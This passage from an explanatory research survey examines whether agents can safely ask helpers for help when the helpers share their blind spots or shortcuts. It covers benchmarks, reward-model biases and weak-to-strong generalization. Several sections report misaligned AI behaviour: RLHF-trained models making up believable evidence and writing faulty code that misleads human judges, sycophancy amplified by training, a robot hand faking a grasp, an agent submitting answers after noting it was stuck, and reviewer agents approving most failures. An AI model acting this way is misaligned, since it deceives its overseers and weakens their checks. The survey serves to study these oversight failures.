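This feedback is noisy. One correction is enough to mark an observation as a blind spot, but an observation with many approvals may still be one, because an ambulance could appear next time. With demonstrations, the agent and the demonstrator may choose different moves only because both are acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimate the true labels statistically and train a classifier to extend them to observations the agent has not yet encountered. This assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size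 or color. The classifier estimates how likely each observation is to be a blind spot, and the agent asks for help where the likelihood is high.

In a version of Flappy Bird, the agent could not tell copper pipes from steel ones, and flying high near copper carried a penalty of 100. An agent that never asked scored about −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. With a map learned from the corrections of a lenient helper, which objected only to serious mistakes, the agent scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. With a map learned from demonstrations and a later review of the moves that differed, it scored −373, worse than never asking. That map wrongly marked the approach to the pipes as safe, so the agent seldom asked there.

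#### A helper that is less than perfect

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then used a helper that didn't always demonstrate the best action, in a second game where the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. With this helper, the accuracy of the estimated labels rose from 47.7% to 92.9%, because the more varied demonstrations made safe and unsafe observations easier to separate. But the agent's score fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the procedure underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked on only 15.4% of steps instead of 28.8%. When the researchers supplied the true frequency of blind spots, the agent that learned from the imperfect helper did better than the one that learned from the perfect helper.

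This helper was mildly imperfect. It chose at random, but only among acceptable actions, and it could still see which fruit was bad. The test therefore shows how careless demonstrations affect the decision to ask, but not what happens when the helper shares the agent's blind spot.

Suppose the driving agent meets 100 vehicles that look like large white cars, and five are ambulances. A helper that can tell the difference approves of driving on 95 times and objects five times, which is enough to mark the observation as a blind spot. If the helper can't tell the difference, it approves all 100 times, and these consistent labels give the agent good statistical grounds for treating the observation as safe. The procedure in effect detects only differences between the agent and the helper, so it can't find a blind spot they share.

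Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the helper could be another machine with different sensors. For example, a camera detects color and a laser scanner detects shape, so the two would be less likely to miss the same things. In an earlier paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), they assume that people have blind spots too, and try to learn both the person's and the agent's so that control can pass to whichever is safer. But that method also gets its labels from mismatches between the person's actions and the agent's, so a mistake they both make produces no label.

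### Simulated helpers in 19 environments

Results from CoinRun, a single game, might not carry over to other settings. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a larger test called YRC-Bench, short for "learning to yield and request control", with 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They compared 23 methods for deciding whether the agent or the helper should act at each step, this time with a penalty for using the helper.

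No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, was again among the strongest methods. Simple confidence scores beat the anomaly detector in ten environments, so the detector's advantage in the earlier CoinRun experiment does not hold generally. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained on the test tasks did better with the raw scene as input than with only the agent's internal representation or output, which suggests that the missing coin is one case of a more common problem.

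The helpers were again right by design. In the mazes and video games, Danesh and colleagues trained the helpers on the test tasks until performance stopped improving. For the robot arms, they used hand-written rules that solve each task. They acknowledge that such helpers may lack the variability and cognitive biases of people.

One part of the benchmark comes close to the missing swap. Danesh and colleagues had to choose a method before seeing the test tasks or the helper, so they simulated both. They used the trained agent as the helper and had it assist a weaker, less-trained version of itself. The agent and helper therefore learned from the same kind of levels. But the simulation runs on the training tasks, where a proxy and the intended goal lead to the same behavior, so the stronger agent supplies the skill the weaker one lacks while any proxy they share stays hidden.

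### When following the helper is itself the proxy

All of these agents learned their task alone and met the helper later. An agent that trains alongside a helper can develop a different problem. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues describe, for example, kept following a partner that led it wrongly. It had reason to pay attention to the partner, because the correct order of the spheres changed at random each round and the partner revealed it. In training, the agent was rewarded only for its own visits, not for following the partner. The partner also disappeared at random during training, so the agent learned to remember the route and continue alone.

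None of this taught the agent to check whether the partner was right. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to start exploring for itself after it followed the partner to the second sphere and received a penalty. Even standing still, which usually earns about zero, would have been better than following.

Such an agent adopts any mistake its helper makes, even if the two shared no misunderstanding beforehand. This suggests a drawback to training with excellent helpers. If the helper is never wrong in training, copying it earns the same reward as doing what is right, so the agent has no reason to learn the difference. Shah and colleagues report a proposal to train with a wider range of helpers, so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it follows.

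Asking can become a proxy goal too. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask the user for their values. The model then correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least once before answering, so an agent's question doesn't prove that it was unsure.

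### Language-model agents that are confidently wrong

Language-model agents can ask in plain words, and some coding products give them a tool for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four models from early 2026 used such a tool. It removed three to five necessary facts, or made them vague, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated person supplied a fact whenever the agent asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks solved within three attempts and the share of missing or vague facts that the agents resolved by asking.

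| Model | Database tasks: all facts given | Must ask | Gaps resolved | Programming tasks: all facts given | Must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

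The helper never gave a false answer, so these are failures to ask, or to ask the right question. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they were missing information, much as the CoinRun agent passes the coin. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of its failures classed under "alignment", it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

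Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for relevant questions and penalizing it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks. However, the reward depends on a list of gaps that people wrote beforehand. If those people shared a misunderstanding with the model, it would not be on the list, and a question about it would count as irrelevant.

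Another approach is to have the agent rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to score the request from 0, when the goal leaves only one correct solution, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent must ask if the score is above a set threshold. This should help with vague requests, but an agent that has settled on a proxy has found what looks like the one correct solution, so it can sincerely report a score of 0.

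#### Confidence and the helper's reliability

Confidence influences when language models ask for help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, the models asked on 38% to 98% of the questions they were least confident about and 0% to 52% of those they were most confident about. Models are therefore least likely to ask for help with the mistakes they make most confidently.

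The helper's reliability had much less influence. When You et al. raised the expert accuracy they reported to the models from 60% to 95%, a model maximizing its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Warning such a model that its helper may be unreliable would probably not make it much more careful about asking. Some models asked even when it could only lower their score. Under the largest penalty for asking, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of their own, but they still asked on 21% to 94% of questions.

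A simple external rule did better by consulting the expert only when the expert's accuracy, minus the penalty for asking, was higher than the model's confidence. With a real second model as the expert, this rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule worked just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer.

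The rule still uses the expert's average accuracy, but it should use the expert's accuracy on the questions the agent passes on. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines this problem for pairs of models, where the first passes difficult cases to a second, more expensive one. If the second model is also only guessing on those cases, passing them on costs money and gains nothing. Confidence can also be a poor guide to when to ask if the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers changes after training, as it does when someone moves the coin.

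#### A reviewer built on the same model

The closest experiment to the missing swap comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewers gave an average probability of 73%, but 35% of the solutions were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%.

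The reviewers also barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Given one success and one failure, they would rate the success higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In 72% of standard reviews of failed tasks, they put the chance of success at 70% or more. If an agent took an estimate that high as permission to proceed, the helper would approve most of its failures.

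Kaddour and colleagues did not give the two agents a shared proxy, and a reviewer that is optimistic about everything would produce similar figures even if it didn't share the agent's misunderstanding. Reviewers were also overconfident about solutions from other companies' models, so the shared origin of agent and reviewer can't be the whole explanation. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failures that they confidently approved from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for right and wrong solutions. For the other two models, estimates fell more for wrong solutions, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

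## How do people come to hold the same shortcut as the agents they train?

People write the examples that agents learn from and rate the answers that agents give, so an agent can pick up their habits. If it later asks the same kind of person for help, that person may approve a mistake the agent learned from people. A person should still be a better helper than a copy of the agent, because people know things that aren't in the training data, such as what coins are for.

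### Careless labels and shared rules of thumb

Careless labeling does surprisingly little damage. An image classifier can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

Errors from a shared rule of thumb are systematic, so they don't average out as random errors do. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers by the rule "the longer one is better", which picks the better answer 90% of the time. Each rater also slips at random 10% of the time and picks the other answer. A single rater is then wrong in 18% of comparisons. A majority vote of 25 raters removes nearly all the slips and cuts the error rate to 10%, but adding more raters can't lower it further. Where the rule fails, a few raters will pick the right answer by accident, but the majority will outvote them. The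 resulting labels are consistent, and a model trained on them can best predict them by learning the rule.

### Shortcuts in sentences that people wrote

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a sentence and asked them to write three more, one for each answer. For the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

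Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MultiNLI's two test sets. Without the first sentence, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

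The workers had left clues in their wording. They often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", made it merely possible by adding a reason or purpose, and kept it true by replacing a specific word with a general one. "Animal" and "outdoors", which both appear in the example in the guidelines, were among the five words most typical of true sentences in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that saw both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the pairs that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the pairs it got wrong. Some of this gap may exist because the second group was harder in other ways, not because it lacked the clues. The model had clearly learned more than the shortcut, but its overall score overstated its skill. The ordinary test could not reveal this because its sentences were written in the same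 way as the training data.

The labels were mostly correct, though. No worker needed to believe that "nobody" makes a sentence false, and a worker who saw an unusual sentence with "nobody" could probably have corrected the model. People can therefore pass a shortcut to an agent without sharing the misunderstanding.

#### Individual writers and common instructions

Models can also learn the habits of particular people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote about 5,500 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. Telling a model who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

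Geva and colleagues then tested models on OpenBookQA questions by people whose work was not in the training data. Across five groups of writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. In both question-answering datasets, adding a small share of a prolific writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's other questions by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty alone did not explain the lower accuracy. The effect was marginal in MultiNLI, which has far more examples, spread more evenly over 380 writers.

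Adding writers helps only if their habits differ, and shared instructions can make those habits alike. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the sample questions that workers on 14 datasets had seen before writing their own. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed a single pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In a dataset about how long events last, all the examples were "how long" questions, as were 87.6% of the test questions. For two datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples, and the pattern was much rarer without them.

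They also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the same model, the smaller model's average score fell from 52.6 on test questions with the pattern to 44.0 on questions without it. The larger model's score fell less, from 54.5 to 50.0, but this doesn't settle whether a capable agent can stop relying on shortcuts it learned from its teachers.

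*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recounts that Poliak's team found similar clues elsewhere. On six of ten datasets, models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label. To make such shortcuts less useful, *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write examples that fooled a current model. The new test was so hard that models of the time gained almost nothing from reading the first sentence. In the last two of three rounds, a model that saw only the second sentence scored about 42%, and one that saw both scored about 43%.

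### What raters reward

Today's AI assistants learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score answers, a "reward model" learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favor a superficial feature, that feature becomes part of the assistant's goal.

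People who rate AI answers don't always know what they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated in late 2023. The participants first said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, then scored up to four models' answers to the same question. The scores were at least as closely related to length, formatting and refusal language as to simple text measures of the qualities in the survey.

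People seem to reward more than an answer's length. Chen and colleagues found that people who said they valued a quality did favor models that other participants considered strong in it, so the text measures probably missed part of what people saw. In another dataset of human preferences, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win. Confidence may be a more serious problem for a helper. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hosking's team in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

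#### From a small lean to a strong preference

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learns from people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined part of the human-labeled data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, they compared the reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority view of three people. Averaged across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

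How much a human helper could correct depends on the feature. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness, so a person could catch many of those errors. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs about lists, so if a list makes a bad answer look good, the person and the model may well both prefer that answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but when the exaggerated feature was agreement with the user, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

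#### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes it worse. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses the user's false belief earns the same reward, and every correction earns the same reward. If δ is the first reward minus the second, their result reduces to

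odds of endorsing after training = odds before training × e<sup>bδ</sup>

where b measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

Suppose raters choose an answer that endorses a false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the standard model of paired choices, δ is about 0.2. A model that endorsed false beliefs 20% of the time before training would endorse them 41% of the time after training with b = 5, and 84% with b = 15. Collecting more ratings from the same crowd would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

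If a model almost never endorses false beliefs before training, training changes it little unless the pressure is very strong. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behavior in every setup.

#### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A natural remedy is to penalize the feature that raters overvalue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

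Their explanation is that superficial features tend to go together in the reward, so suppressing one leaves an incentive to exploit the others. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real improvement from a switch to another superficial feature, because the trained model produces different answers from those in the test. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this substitution. A helper who has learned to distrust long answers may therefore face short, confident ones that are just as wrong.

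### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who judged it. A language model can similarly learn to write arguments that look sound to the people judging them but aren't.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They had people judge the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The judges could read the text or run the program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

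After training, the judges approved more answers, but the models were barely more accurate. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
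| Questions, reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are close to r, the failure-rate formula's term for the helper's error rate on the agent's mistakes. In the first row, the judges caught 59 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards. The judges had not become less careful, since those who checked programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after training.

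The trained question-answering model made up more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model often wrote faulty code that passed every test the judges thought of. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the judge accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so judges relied more on the tests they wrote themselves.

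Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and are now old, and the judges worked under time limits, so the effect may differ in size for current assistants or for experts with more time.

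#### Why the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss

Training an agent for approval can make its reviewer less useful, even if the agent learns no new tricks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents that carry out safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Much of that research consists of tasks where people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future system. If training rewards research that reviewers approve, it corrects only the errors they notice.

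An example with invented numbers shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 80 are easy to see and 20 are hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so they miss 26 errors in total. Training then removes 95% of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones, which leaves 4 easy errors and 18 hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
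|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 4 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | about 17 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 26% | about 75% |

The agent has improved a lot, and fewer errors get through. But r has risen from 26% to about 75%, so asking the reviewers now prevents a much smaller share of the agent's mistakes than their past record suggests.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the argument. They compared acceptance rates on problems that the model failed both times and found that wrong answers to the same problems had become harder to catch, so the rise in acceptance can't be due only to easy problems dropping out of the pool.

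### Judges who have already seen the answer

A person can also come to share an agent's mistake just by reading its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in two ways in *Confirmation Bias*, beginning with a reanalysis of an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman's team. In that experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone.

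Bowman's team suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues found that, in 399 attempts at factual questions, longer conversations tended to have worse results. People sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

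That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any real checking. On questions the person can't answer, the person accepts every mistake the model makes, so r is 1. Those questions become a larger share as models take on harder problems. The reanalysis found no such pattern in a second task, which used stories too long to read in the time allowed.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on how to check its answer.

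Doing research raised people's average confidence in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was correct. The group with the model's suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and the other group got 74%. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without research.

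Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. The experiment can't fully isolate this bias, because everyone saw the model's answer before doing research. Online sources might have led some people to the same wrong answer anyway. Becoming more confident in a usually reliable adviser is also partly reasonable when a search turns up no objection. But the search is weak evidence if the person wouldn't recognize an objection. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

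### Where human and machine errors differ

People and machines often make different mistakes, which is the main reason to hope that a human helper can protect an agent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared people and image-recognition networks on the same pictures. They measured "error consistency" as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

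Here, two judges agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is the rate their accuracies would produce by chance. When the judges have the same error rate, κ equals the error correlation ρ used earlier.

The networks' errors were very consistent with one another, even across different designs, but their consistency with people's errors was only slightly above chance. So in this task, a person would have been a much better check on a network than a second network. The overlap with people's errors varies between networks, however. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and a larger team, found that networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times more data often made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

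#### When a pair beats its better member

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) showed in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* that combining a person's judgment with a machine's can give better results than either alone, even if one is more accurate, as long as the difference in accuracy is small enough. The more correlated their confidence scores are, the smaller that difference must be.

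A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two judges each give a score for a yes-or-no question, with normally distributed errors in the scores, and the pair decides by adding the scores. The better judge is right 90% of the time. If the errors in their scores are independent, the pair beats the better judge as long as the other is right more than 70% of the time. The other judge needs about 78% if the correlation is 0.3 and 84% if it is 0.6. With a correlation of 1, no weaker partner improves the result. (This correlation concerns the sizes of the errors in the scores, so it is not the same as ρ.)

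People and AI systems often fail to gain from working together. Recchia and colleagues summarize a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, though studies from the last two years showed no overall effect. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could chat with an older language model got 69% of difficult questions right, while the model alone got 75%.

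One likely reason is that the calculation assumes two separate judgments, but a person reviewing an agent's answer has already seen it. A person who answers first will disagree with the agent where their errors differ, while one who only looks for faults in the agent's answer may miss an unfamiliar kind of error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can learn the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

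Unlike the vision networks, which learned to label pictures, an assistant trained on people's ratings learns what people find convincing. A low overlap measured before such training may therefore overstate how much protection a human helper gives afterwards.

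## Can a capable agent outgrow its helper's shortcut?

An agent that learns from a helper's labels doesn't have to copy all of the helper's mistakes. A large language model knows a lot about many tasks before anyone gives it labels, and the labels may do little more than show it which task to perform. The model can then end up more accurate than the helper. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they call the helper the teacher and the agent the student.

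### Small teachers and large students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could one day train models more capable than themselves, so they let small models stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a large model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure compares the three accuracies:

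performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

In a test with photographs, the teacher got 56.6% right and the student got 64.2%. With correct labels, the student would have reached 74.9%, so it closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10%. An extra training term rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. On the language tasks, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. These models are outdated, but researchers still use the experimental design and the measure of recovery.

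Burns and colleagues also warned that a student can learn its teacher's errors instead of the task. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

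How much a student copies depends on the kind of error. In one experiment, the teacher's labels were wrong at random, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. In another, the student could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When random noise was added to this second teacher's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been without the noise, so it had corrected the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

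Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But these students had not been trained to predict a small model's errors. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict human judgments very well, including the errors. A human teacher's shortcut may therefore be easier to copy than a small model's.

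### Cows, camels and two minority fractions

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that learned from unbalanced data. In its example, a program tells cows from camels in photographs, most of which show cows on pasture and camels in the desert. The core feature is the animal itself, which determines the right label. The group feature is whether the background is typical for that animal. A cow in the desert belongs to the minority group.

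Two fractions matter, called L and U here. L is the share of minority pictures in the labeled data that the teacher learned from, and U is their share in the unlabeled pictures that the teacher then labels for the student. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels.

The results are simplest when pseudolabels are unlimited and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

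teacher's error = k + D(T − L)²

student's error = 1 + D(U − L)²

Here T is the share of minority pictures in the test, and D measures how sharply the teacher's representation separates typical from untypical pictures. The number k is one plus the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the background, so it is at least 2.

If U equals L, the second term in the student's error disappears and the student always beats the teacher. Suppose k is 2, D is 20, L is 40% and half the test pictures are minority ones. The teacher's error is then 2.2. The student's error is 1 if 40% of its unlabeled pictures are also minority ones, but 2.8 if only 10% are, which is higher than the teacher's. More pseudolabels would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

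This happens because the student averages the teacher's background-related errors over the pictures it sees. These errors largely cancel if the pictures come in the same mix the teacher learned from. Otherwise, some of the error remains, and the student learns it as part of the task.

#### Tests on real images

Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairings of five pretrained vision models, training only the last layer of each. They used four sets of images:

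- Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird
- BFFHQ, where age goes along with gender in photographs of faces
- ImageNet-9, where the background goes along with the object
- BG-COCO, their own set, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors

Adding minority pictures to the student's data usually helped when the teacher was trained on balanced data and usually hurt when it was trained on unbalanced data. In the latter case, average accuracy fell for seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset, as the student's pictures went from unbalanced to balanced. The biased teacher labels the added pictures, so collecting more of the unusual cases, a natural remedy for a spurious correlation, can make the student less accurate.

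The paper's remedy is to train the student once, keep the pictures it is most confident about, and train it again on those. The second round uses a loss function that limits the penalty for disagreeing with any single label. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

| Dataset | Biased teacher, balanced pictures: all groups | Worst group | Balanced teacher, biased pictures: all groups | Worst group |
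|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | not defined | 12.2% | not defined |

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and it doesn't need to be told which pictures belong to the minority group. With a biased teacher, though, the pictures on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The student improves because leaving out the other pictures exposes it to fewer of the teacher's mistakes. It must have learned what it knows about cows in the desert from its earlier training.

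The theory also covers a milder problem than the one in CoinRun. Both models can represent the correct answer, and a teacher with unlimited labeled data would make no errors, even if few of its pictures came from the minority group. In CoinRun, no number of extra levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have taught the agent that the coin was the goal.

### Asking the teacher afterwards

Suppose the student becomes an agent that can ask its former teacher for help. Even if it beats the teacher on average, it can repeat all of the teacher's errors on the rare cases that matter.

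Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 pictures by their backgrounds, and 50 of them have an unusual background. The teacher gets all 50 wrong and makes random mistakes on 95 of the other 950, so its accuracy is 85.5%. A student trained on these labels averages out the random mistakes but learns the background rule, so its accuracy is 95%. If correct labels would have made the student perfect, it has recovered 66% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and 100%, more than GPT-4 typically did with a GPT-2-level teacher.

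The teacher now confirms every mistake the student makes, so r is 100%. The teacher also gets 10% of the other pictures wrong. If the student asks about half of its mistakes and 5% of the pictures it gets right, as in the earlier example, its failure rate rises from 5.0% to 5.5%, so it would do better not to ask.

These numbers are invented, but Burns and colleagues report something that points the same way. For yes-or-no questions, the share of cases that both models get wrong is

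(a + eₛ + eₜ − 1) / 2

where a is how often they agree, and eₛ and eₜ are the error rates of student and teacher. With ordinary training on the teacher's labels, students often agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Whenever that happens, the formula implies that the teacher shares more than half of the student's remaining mistakes. For example, if the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, the student 20%, and they agree on 75% of questions, then r is 62.5%. Independent errors would make it 30%, so a helper that had no part in the training might catch more of the student's mistakes.

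### A student without an advantage

Liu and colleagues assume that the student represents the task more efficiently than the teacher and partly separates the animal from its background. They find that the gain shrinks as the two models' representations become more alike. If the student encodes the background exactly as the teacher does, it becomes a copy of the teacher, and their general formula gives both models the same error, whatever the mix of unlabeled pictures.

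Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why more generally. They divide a teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so it beats the teacher only if the second part is larger than the error the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student has an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

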